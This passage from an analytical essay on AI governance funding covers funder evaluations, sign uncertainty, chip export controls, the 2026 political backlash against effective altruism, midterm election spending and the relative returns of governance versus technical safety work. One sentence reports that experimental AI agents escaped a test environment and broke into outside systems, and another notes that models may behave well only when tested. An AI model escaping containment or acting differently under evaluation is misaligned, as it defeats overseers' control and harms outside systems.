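None of the large funders appears to have published a retrospective evaluation of its AI governance grants. Berger's letter lists Coefficient Giving's biggest successes, including health grants that the funder estimates have saved more than 100,000 lives and farming work that has improved the lives of more than 3 billion animals. For AI, the letter claims that Coefficient Giving "jumpstarted the field" and supported organizations that went on to do important work. That claim has no number attached and describes an intermediate step between funding and lower risk. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* on its fund for global catastrophic risks gives the year's impact as $1.67 million granted to ten projects, which measures spending, and then mostly describes what the grants are meant to do.

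The funders probably know more than they publish. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that grantmaking staff make and track predictions about the main outcomes of the grants they approve. Open Philanthropy once checked how such predictions turned out. *Open Philanthropy*, a wiki page on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes their calibration as excellent and their accuracy as better than chance but not very impressive.

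Well-calibrated forecasts don't always help a funder choose between grants. Suppose four of a funder's ten grants succeed. A grantmaker who gave each grant a 40 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help in choosing between them. A colleague who gave five grants an 80 percent chance, of which four succeeded, and the other five no chance is equally well calibrated, and those forecasts are far more useful. Open Philanthropy's staff were apparently closer to the first grantmaker than they would like. They were honest about their uncertainty, which hits-based giving requires, but less good at telling which grants would do well.

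Outsiders have less and less information about the funder's grants. Berger wrote in 2025 that its public grants database generally leaves out money it directs for donors other than Good Ventures, and that he might retire the database. The funder directed more than $200 million for such donors in 2025.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which has closed, may have the most promising material for an evaluation. It made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million and scored applications against a threshold. Those scores allow the regression discontinuity design that an auditor proposed for fellowships, with work on AI risk two years later as the outcome. However, most applicants were individuals or small projects, many of them technical, and some rejected applicants will have found money elsewhere. Lightcone Commons already holds almost all the applications that applicants agreed to share.

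## When governance research does harm or provokes a backlash

Citations, placements and adopted provisions measure how much an organization influenced a decision. A funder also needs to know whether the influence did good. This is often unclear in AI governance because of sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. In its 2020 account of its governance grants, Open Philanthropy asked whether tighter AI rules in the US and Europe would make a catastrophe less likely, or more likely by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. It was also unsure about the effects of faster AI progress, which might make politics more cooperative through economic growth or leave too little time to prepare. It had no fixed list of goals because its views were still changing.

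### The arithmetic of sign uncertainty

A footnote to that account compares two grants of $1 million each. Both have a 40 percent chance of creating 100 units of some social benefit, but only one can do harm.

| | Grant that can only fail | Grant that can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no effect (0) | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of harm (−100) | 0% | 20% |
| Chance of benefit (+100) | 40% | 40% |
| Expected value | (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 | (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 |
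| Cost per expected unit | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The second grant is twice as likely to do good as harm, but its expected value is half that of the first. If its chance of harm rose to 40 percent, its expected value would be zero. Open Philanthropy concluded that hits-based giving can tolerate more failures that have no effect than failures that do harm.

A funder could expect four policy changes from ten grants of the first kind and six from ten of the second, but two of those six would be harmful. A funder who counts influence would wrongly choose the second kind. Most impact metrics have this flaw, because they give a harmful provision that becomes law as much credit as a good one.

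Making many grants also doesn't remove the problem if the grantees share a goal. When the second grant has an effect, there is a one-in-three chance that the effect is harmful. If the harm comes from the goal itself, funding ten organizations that pursue it still leaves a one-in-three chance that every success does damage.

If research on the goal could reveal in advance which cases would turn out badly, the funder could stay out of them, and the expected value would rise from 20 to 40. A study that leads a funder to drop a harmful campaign may be worth more than the campaign's success. This helps to explain why Open Philanthropy gave priority to research on which goals would have good effects.

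### How a success can do harm

Officials in both American parties worry about China, so an organization that wants them to listen has reason to present AI policy as a race between nations. Open Philanthropy funded advice to governments on technology competition between great powers, through grants to CSET and the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. But opponents of safety rules may use the same argument. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), the Trump administration contends that the safety movement's outlook would make America fall behind China. Truthdig's opinion article *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once American primacy counts as a matter of national security, the administration can call any slowdown dangerous.

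Nobody has traced the administration's argument to a think tank's report. Companies and generals had their own reasons to compete with China, and the idea is simple enough that politicians could have thought of it themselves. Defenders of the race framing can add that concern about China won bipartisan support for chip export controls. An evaluator could look for harm by checking whether opponents of safety rules cite an institute's work on China in their speeches and letters, and should count any such citations among the harms of that work.

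AI governance research organizations may have had a large effect on chip export controls, so it matters a great deal whether the controls do good. Critics argue that cutting China off from advanced chips pushes it to build its own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent. Huang has a financial interest in opposing the controls because they reduce Nvidia's sales, and its falling market share does not show how fast Chinese chipmakers would have grown without them. China had already set up a state fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the controls. The founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said in 2024 that the chip ban troubled his company more than any shortage of money. This suggests that the controls slowed Chinese developers at first, though they could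 still speed up Chinese chipmaking later.

Suppose the controls cut Chinese developers' computing power by 50 units a year for six years, then raise it by 30 units a year because the local industry grew faster. If the aim is to keep that computing power low when very powerful AI arrives, the controls do good if it arrives in year four and harm if it arrives in year ten. Two evaluators with the same evidence about chips can therefore disagree about whether the controls do good or harm because they expect very powerful AI at different times.

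Voluntary commitments may do harm if companies use them to argue that a law is unnecessary. Trump's June 2026 order, which kept early access voluntary after several developers had already agreed to it, is consistent with this, but industry objections could also explain the weaker text. But voluntary commitments may also help, because legislators may find it easier to require what companies already do. By GovAI's account, the California and New York laws built on companies' own safety frameworks.

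A better test began in September 2026, when six companies signed a joint commitment with the White House while several AI safety bills were pending in Congress. If those bills fail, an evaluator can search hearings and floor speeches for members who cited the commitment as a reason to wait, and compare them with members who proposed writing it into law.

Rules can also be wrong or come too early. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems because the standards for those systems were late. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, some dangerous models will fall below a rule's computing threshold, and officials may believe that the rule still covers them.

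The usual reply is that governments can correct a bad rule, while waiting for certainty leaves no rule at all. This argument is reasonable for a reporting duty, which a government can easily revise. It is weaker for a law that creates an agency or industry with a stake in keeping the law, since policies tend to persist once adopted.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

An organization can also do damage by provoking opposition. One of the stated goals of Leading the Future, whose super PACs can spend without limit on elections, was to counter calls from "doomer" AI critics, who warn of catastrophe, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In October 2025, its offshoot Build American AI was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal instead of state rules, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

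Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in November 2025 that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had caused public distrust of AI. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or moratoriums, and who argues that much of their money comes from a small circle of donors in effective altruism.

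The attacks intensified in September 2026. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI that drew 173 million views. Leaders of several AI companies then called for slower development. Within days the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", according to Forlini, and Trump told Huang, "The whole thing is a hoax". Curi and Caputo obtained a memo circulating in the White House in which a Trump political adviser wrote that the movement put "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare (*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

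Journalists meanwhile examined the money, including in Crozier's (2026) *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Pirate Wires (2026) warned that well over $100 billion could flow to philanthropy once employees of OpenAI and Anthropic can sell their shares. Criticism also came from the left. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth. The civil society group AlgorithmWatch complained in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that effective altruism and its concern for the far future receive "outsized resources". The group says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to treating them as the only subject.

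The people under attack gave different answers. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had already said of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology." Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), the philosopher Peter Singer pointed to $1.4 billion that donors have sent to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives.

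These replies address the accusation that the movement cares little for living people, but not the narrower one that a few like-minded donors pay for much of the research and advocacy on AI rules. The organizations' own funding pages show that the second accusation is largely accurate, although that does not make the research wrong.

Some critics say AI companies warn of danger to get rules that only big companies can meet. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere. But sincere people can still write a rule that shuts out small competitors,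 so an evaluator should examine what the rule costs a small company rather than the motives behind it.

### Did governance work cause the backlash?

Much of the opposition to AI regulation would have existed without any think tank. A push in Congress to limit state AI laws failed twice in 2025, according to NOTUS, well before the campaign against effective altruism reached its height. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI companies, each gave $25 million to the super PAC network Leading the Future (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Investors with that much at stake had reason to fight regulation no matter who proposed it. Still, the network's promise to counter "doomer" warnings shows that those warnings affected its message, and perhaps its size.

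For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts through keyword searches, identified dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Posts in all nine categories spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston found that many of the posts came from accounts with links to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, though some prominent critics had no known ties to any of them.

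Johnston sympathizes with the safety advocates and chose the accounts because they were attacking those advocates, so the sample can't show what share of all criticism came from industry. The dates are more reliable, and they suggest that the September attacks were set off by an employee's resignation and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, not by any institute's report. METR did become the subject of one of the nine lines.

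Two critics argue that a network of effective altruists prepared the ground for these events. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) describes Coxon as a long-standing believer in AI doom who timed his departure with help from allies. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation in a Stanford student newspaper, examines the people behind *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter in which more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the government to support slower development. Two nonprofits helped organize the letter, and Wang shows that a leader of one had held an account on the effective altruism movement's online forum since 2015 and had been a director at Longview Philanthropy.

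Such ties are common in a small field, so they would probably exist whether or not anyone had coordinated the letter's message. Wang's chronology also includes a strong rival cause. A week before the letter, OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days later, before the letter appeared.

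Governance work probably caused little of the opposition to rules but helped determine whom the opponents attacked. Shared donors made it easy to allege a conspiracy, and fellowships that placed people in government made the allegation more alarming. These attacks may lead a Republican official to stop taking an institute's calls, even if the official's own voters want regulation.

Forlini reports a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and notes that sentiment against AI appeared to have grown since the administration's campaign began. The incidents and the resignation were in the news at the same time, so the campaign may have had no effect on public opinion. The poll also measured fear of AI, so an evaluator can't use it to judge whether people trust a particular institute.

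### Money in the elections

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organizers attributed the surge in donations to anger at the industry's attacks on candidates who favoured regulation, so the industry's spending may have provoked a backlash.

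The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Leading the Future gained very little because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

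By October the network was in difficulty. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it received no new donations in the third quarter and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI staff. Meanwhile, new PACs that favour safeguards were raising and spending money. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. The article appeared in *Transformer*, whose own reporting may have helped provoke the OpenAI staff, but the figures on donations and spending come from official filings.

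The November results are hard to read as a verdict on AI policy. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats and that most Republicans backed by either side in close races lost. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that Democrats won control of Congress, helped by anger over data centres. A Republican who supported AI safeguards could therefore have lost for reasons unrelated to safeguards.

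Win rates are an especially poor guide. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that boasted of a 92 percent success rate, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. AI networks could inflate their win rates in the same way. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to an analysis in The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes.

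American charities may not take part in election campaigns, so most AI governance research organizations have no say in this spending, but it can still damage their reputations. An official who sees Anthropic fund one side of an election may become suspicious of an institute that recommends the rules Anthropic supports, even if the institute has never taken the company's money.

### Entering the costs

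An evaluator can count harm alongside benefit and hold both to the same standard of evidence. For each policy an organization claims to have influenced, someone outside the organization would estimate the chances that it does good, nothing or harm, and write down what evidence would reveal harm. For chip controls, that evidence might be Chinese chip production in 2030 above what independent forecasters had expected without the controls. Multiplying the estimates by the organization's probable contribution gives a figure that can be negative.

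Assessing backlash also requires estimating what would have happened without a campaign. Suppose an institute's public campaign raises the chance that its bill passes by four percentage points, and the hostile response lowers it by one. The same response also lowers the chances of three other institutes' bills by two points each, and each of those bills is as valuable as the first. The campaign gained three points for its own bill but lost six elsewhere, a net loss of three. The institute would still count the campaign as a success in its annual report. A funder who supports all four institutes could discover the loss by asking the other three whether officials had become harder to reach.

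The evaluator should leave out hostility that would have arisen anyway. One way to estimate the avoidable part is to compare institutes that take money from donors linked to effective altruism with similar institutes that don't, and count each group's meetings with Republican offices before and after September 2026. If meetings fell equally in both groups, the donors' reputation was probably not the cause. If they fell mainly in the first group, the difference is a harm caused by the funding, and the evaluator should count it against the donors, since the institutes may have had no other source of money.

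An assessment should also count the attention that follows an attack. Robinson told eNCA that people had become curious about effective altruism, and pointed to attendance at its October conference in New York. A funder should also avoid penalizing an institute just for causing controversy. The rules that would cost an industry the most money provoke the most resistance, so an institute could avoid controversy by working only on proposals that no company opposes.

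## Comparing the returns to governance and technical safety funding

A funder who has estimated the net benefit of a governance grant still has to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. For many donors in this field, the main alternative is technical safety research, which aims to make AI systems themselves behave safely. Nobody has measured the returns to either well enough to rank them, so funders rely on rough models, argument and one another's choices.

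### What a comparison needs

Think tanks report their results as bills and technical laboratories as papers, so comparing them requires a common unit. The obvious one is the reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe, but nobody can observe that directly, so any estimate of it is a judgement.

The comparison also requires marginal returns, the benefit of the next dollar, which can differ sharply from average returns. Suppose $100 million of technical work has lowered the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and $20 million of governance work has lowered it by 0.1 points. Technical work has achieved twice as much per dollar. But if the best technical projects are already funded, the next $10 million might lower the risk by 0.02 points if spent on technical work and by 0.04 points if spent on governance.

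Funders in both fields should also ask whether someone else would have done the work without their money. AI companies, for instance, do a lot of technical safety research themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted the companies' published papers by topic and counted, for example, nine on safety evaluations and none on multi-agent safety, which concerns systems in which many AIs interact. Outside money for multi-agent safety would therefore have replaced less company work. The gap has since narrowed. In 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners offered up to $10 million for multi-agent safety, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

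### Why technical results are hard to credit too

Technical work looks easier to assess because an experimenter can run a model with and without a new technique and compare the results. This comparison shows whether the technique works on today's model in the laboratory, but not whether companies will use it, whether it will work on a much more capable model, or whether anyone is safer as a result.

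Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows that even universal adoption of a safety method is weak evidence that funding it reduced risk. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then rewards the first model for answers that the second one scores highly. Safety researchers helped to develop the method. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 dataset of the field's events, grants and papers, finds 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard practice across machine learning. No think tank's work has been adopted that widely. But companies wanted chatbots that follow instructions, so someone would probably have developed the method soon anyway. The method also made AI products more useful, which may have sped up the development of more dangerous ones.

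Sign uncertainty also applies to technical grants. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that funders choose alignment projects without measuring how much each one also advances AI capabilities, and that researchers have no agreed criterion for measuring this. Research on detecting jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) can also help people write them. The paper's case is mainly theoretical, so it gives little idea of how much alignment funding also advances capabilities.

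### Cost-effectiveness models

The most explicit public models date from 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned estimates for programmes that bring people into safety research. The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work by a research scientist of standard ability on a standard topic, and the modellers adjust for differences in job, ability and topic. A programme's benefit is the expected number of these years with the programme minus the expected number without it.

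The estimates range from 4.7 research years per $1 million for Atlas, a $9 million programme, to 29,000 for a social event at a machine-learning conference. The event cost $5,200 and, in the model, produces 150 extra research years. The width of this range probably reflects the assumptions more than real differences between the programmes.

The assumption about timing also matters a great deal. The modellers treat research as 20 percent less valuable for each year it is delayed, so one research year now is worth about six in eight years' time, when a current student might finish a PhD. Someone who thinks research becomes 20 percent more valuable each year, because researchers will have better models to study, would value a year now at only 0.23 of a year then. The two estimates of what a research year now is worth differ by a factor of about 26.

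The framework gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, an acknowledged omission, so it can't compare governance with technical work. Adding governance would require knowing how much a year of policy work is worth relative to a year of research, which is what the comparison is supposed to find out. The models are now mostly of historical interest, but they did subtract what would have happened without each programme, which annual reports rarely do.

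### Surveys, headcounts and funding splits

Surveys of AI researchers mostly cover how dangerous AI is, which has little bearing on where the next dollar should go. No published survey appears to include grantmakers' estimates of what another $1 million would achieve in governance and in technical work. Such estimates would need careful interpretation, because people tend to know and value their own field, and by Jason Green-Lowe's count most grantmakers come from research.

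*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that in 2022 about 300 people worked in technical safety research and 100 in non-technical work such as governance. If progress in each field grows with the square root of its size, one more person in non-technical work adds about 1.7 times as much as one more in technical research. This assumes that the two fields would be equally valuable at equal size, which is disputed. A reader also noted that the analysis leaves out dozens of organizations.

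The available funding figures for both fields are incomplete. *A genealogy of AI safety* records itemized grants of $18.4 million for governance and $24.6 million for technical safety in 2023. It describes a 46-fold rise in governance grants since 2018, but its series omits 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found CSET. That grant exceeds all the governance funding in the series from 2020 to 2023. The technical safety figure excludes what companies spend on their own research.

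More recent totals don't separate governance from technical safety funding. Manifund's list of 13 funders has no separate columns for the two, though some of the funders clearly specialize. Schmidt Sciences pays mainly for academic research, while the Astralis Foundation supports governance in Europe and international cooperation in Asia. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants into causes such as AI (86 percent) and biosecurity (7 percent), but doesn't divide the AI share. Amateur counts can be badly wrong. One advocate for more political giving found only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving published for 2025, but a reader replied that the search had missed grants of more than $1 million each to GovAI, the Center for a New American Security and others.

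Even an accurate split of funding between governance and technical safety would be weak evidence about returns, because it reflects what donors believe and what the law and their reputations allow them to support. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient Giving says it can typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as its main funder's marginal AI safety grants, partly because some organizations are a poor fit for that funder. Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors when it made this estimate, but the reasoning is sound, since the best marginal grant depends on the donor.

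Grantmakers' time may be scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which Coefficient Giving's AI teams used to recruit staff, says that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. If so, a funder should compare returns per hour of grantmakers' time as well as per dollar. This favours very large grants, such as the one to Resolution, over governance grants of a few hundred thousand dollars that may take nearly as long to investigate.

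### The dispute among donors

The fullest published argument for putting policy first is a 2025 report by Michael Dickens, commissioned by Rethink Priorities, the charity that houses IAPS. Dickens chose policy over technical safety because policy gets much less money and several large funders were already looking for neglected technical ideas. Dickens also considers policy more tractable, arguing that researchers know they are nowhere near solving alignment, whereas California's legislature passed a strong AI safety bill in 2024 that failed only because the governor vetoed it. California enacted a weaker transparency law a year later, which fits this view, though that law is far from the moratorium Dickens wants.

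Dickens acknowledges that the report makes no serious attempt to estimate how much money goes to each side, that it took three months to write, and that he has no background in policy. The report is better evidence that policy work is neglected than that another dollar there would lower the risk by more, since difficulty making progress can keep a field small.

### Jones on total spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, applies the value of a statistical life to the risk of extinction from AI. US agencies use a value of about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

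That is what removing the whole risk would be worth, and spending may remove only part of it. In Jones's model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers:

- how much the risk falls, in percentage terms, when spending rises by 1 percent;
- the size of the risk;
- the value of a person's remaining life, as a multiple of a year's consumption.

Multiplying the cautious values of 0.01, 1 percent and 180 gives 1.8 percent. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the simulations, it was zero because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford.

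Jones assumes the first of the three numbers and uses one figure for all safety spending, but dividing the money between governance and technical work requires a figure for each. If both kinds of work reduce the same risk, the best division funds each in proportion to its figure. Suppose 1 percent more governance money lowers the risk by 0.002 percent, and 1 percent more technical money lowers it by 0.008 percent. Governance should then get a fifth of the total. Jones has no evidence on either figure, so the argument supports a larger budget but doesn't show how to divide it. It also sets only an upper limit on what safety is worth and doesn't show that AI is the best use of a donor's money, since the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best health charities save a life for roughly $5,000.

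The paper ends with the question of whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train AI models, to pay for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) addresses that question with a model of how one laboratory should divide its computing power between safety, capability and serving customers. It doesn't include governance organizations, although a GPU tax would be a governance measure that funds technical work.

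### Time multiplied by researchers

One informal model does put the two kinds of work into a single formula. Knight Lee (2024), in *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, proposes on the forum LessWrong that progress on alignment is roughly

A = T × √N

where T is the time left before superintelligent AI arrives and N is the number of trained researchers. Doubling the time doubles the progress. Doubling the researchers multiplies it by only about 1.4, because some steps take time however many people work on them.

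If a policy delay adds 10 percent to T, progress rises by 10 percent. Because progress is proportional to √N, getting the same gain from hiring would take 1.1², or 1.21, times as many researchers, an increase of 21 percent. No grant is certain to cause such a delay. If a grant has a 1 percent chance of causing it, the expected gain in progress is 0.1 percent, which equals the gain from about 0.2 percent more researchers.

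The square root is a guess, so the table also shows other exponents. An exponent of 1 means each new researcher adds as much as the last, and 0.25 means researchers mostly duplicate one another's work.

| Chance that the grant causes the delay | Equivalent rise in researchers, exponent 0.25 | Exponent 0.5 (Lee) | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46% | 21% | 10% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
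| 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

The exponent changes the answer by a factor of about four, while the probability, which funders know least about, changes it by a factor of a thousand.

Suppose there are 1,000 researchers who cost $300,000 a year each, and five years remain. A 10 percent delay is six months. A 1 percent chance of causing it is worth two extra researchers for five years, or $3 million, so a $1 million governance grant is a better use of money than hiring if its chance of causing the delay is above about one in 300. Delay becomes more valuable as technical funding grows. With 10,000 researchers, the threshold falls to one in 3,000, because ten times as many people would use the extra six months.

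Reaching one in 300 is harder than it may sound, because the grant has to cause a delay that would not otherwise have happened, and the delay has to affect every leading developer, which Lee points out means those in both the United States and China. Most governance work doesn't aim at delay. Incident reporting and chip-location checks might make AI safer without increasing T, and the formula doesn't count that benefit.

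The value of the extra time also depends on how well people use it. If the added months are half as productive as average ones, the 21 percent falls to about 10 percent, and if they are twice as productive, it rises to 44 percent. Lee expects regulation to slow AI more at the beginning than near the end, when researchers would have the most capable models to study, which points towards the lower figure. Rules might also break down under pressure and allow a sudden jump in capability. But a delay gives more people time to train. If the number of researchers also grew by 10 percent, the combined effect would be equivalent to having 33 percent more researchers.

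The formula ignores losses from delay such as the services that customers go without, which *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* does include. Lee put the cost to companies of doubling the time at about $5 trillion. The same gain in progress would take eight times as much alignment funding, which Lee estimated as a rise from $0.2 billion to $1.6 billion a year. The 13 funders on Manifund's list are expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though this total includes some double counting and not all of it is for alignment. Lee was therefore right that money would be easier to get than time. But the next eightfold rise would cost more than $10 billion a year, so the comparison now favours time more than it did in 2024.

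### Techniques need rules, and rules need techniques

Lee's formula multiplies its two terms, so raising one has more effect when the other is large. The same holds for a safety technique's effectiveness and its adoption. Suppose a technique removes 80 percent of the risk at any developer that uses it, but its users account for only 20 percent of the total risk. It then removes 16 percent of the total. A rule that raised the users' share to 30 percent would bring this to 24 percent, while research that raised the technique's effectiveness to 90 percent would bring it only to 18 percent. If the technique removed 20 percent of the risk and its users accounted for 80 percent, the same 10-point gains would reverse the result, with research bringing the reduction to 24 percent and the rule to 18 percent.

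Whether technical knowledge or governance is scarcer differs from problem to problem. Companies know a good deal about protecting files from theft but scored very poorly on their commitments to protect model weights, so rules or incentives are probably missing there. Nobody can reliably tell whether a highly capable model is behaving well only because it is being tested, so a law requiring developers to rule this out would be unenforceable. The EU had a milder version of this problem when its standards for high-risk systems ran late.

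Some research can count as either technical or governance work, which is another reason to distrust estimates that divide funding neatly between the two. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), whose many contributors include researchers at GovAI and IAPS, describes technical work, such as checking a chip's location, that helps officials see where action is needed, judge whether a measure would work, and enforce it.

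Companies may adopt a safety technique without rules if it has a low "safety tax", meaning that it is easy to add and barely reduces a model's capabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that a low safety tax makes adoption more likely. It tests a method that adds synthetic documents to the data a company already uses for training, with only a small effect on the model's general abilities. Technical research that lowers the safety tax can therefore reduce the need for rules. Rules matter most for techniques that work but that no company would use alone, because a rival that skipped them would gain an advantage.

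### The case for each side, and for a mixture

The best argument for funding technical work is that its results last and can be used anywhere. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI, but a published technique remains available after an election, even to developers in countries with no AI law. Companies have commercial reasons to want safe products, so getting them to adopt an effective and cheap technique doesn't require defeating a well-funded industry lobby. This argument is strongest for neglected topics and weakest for research that companies would pay for anyway.

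Philanthropic funding displaces less company money in governance than in technical safety, because companies have little reason to fund independent work on rules that would bind them, and some spend heavily to prevent such rules. A rule can also apply to the developer least interested in safety, who may be the one that matters most. If a policy gives technical researchers more time, it raises the value of all their work. However, most attempts to change policy fail, and a successful one may do harm.

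The case for funding a mixture rests on diminishing returns and on the way each kind of work makes the other more valuable. In Lee's formula, 1 percent more researchers adds 0.5 percent to progress. Suppose 1 percent more governance money adds 0.1 percent to the time available. Dividing the budget in proportion to these effects, as in the extension of Jones's model, gives governance one-sixth. If governance adds only 0.01 percent, its share falls to about 2 percent.

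Governance received 43 percent of the grant money itemized for the two fields for 2023. Under this formula, that share would be right only if a 1 percent increase in governance funding added nearly 0.4 percent to the time, which seems optimistic. But the formula ignores everything governance does besides causing delay. It also covers all technical spending, including the companies' own, so donors who want the overall balance to be right should give governance a larger share of their money than its share of total spending under the formula.
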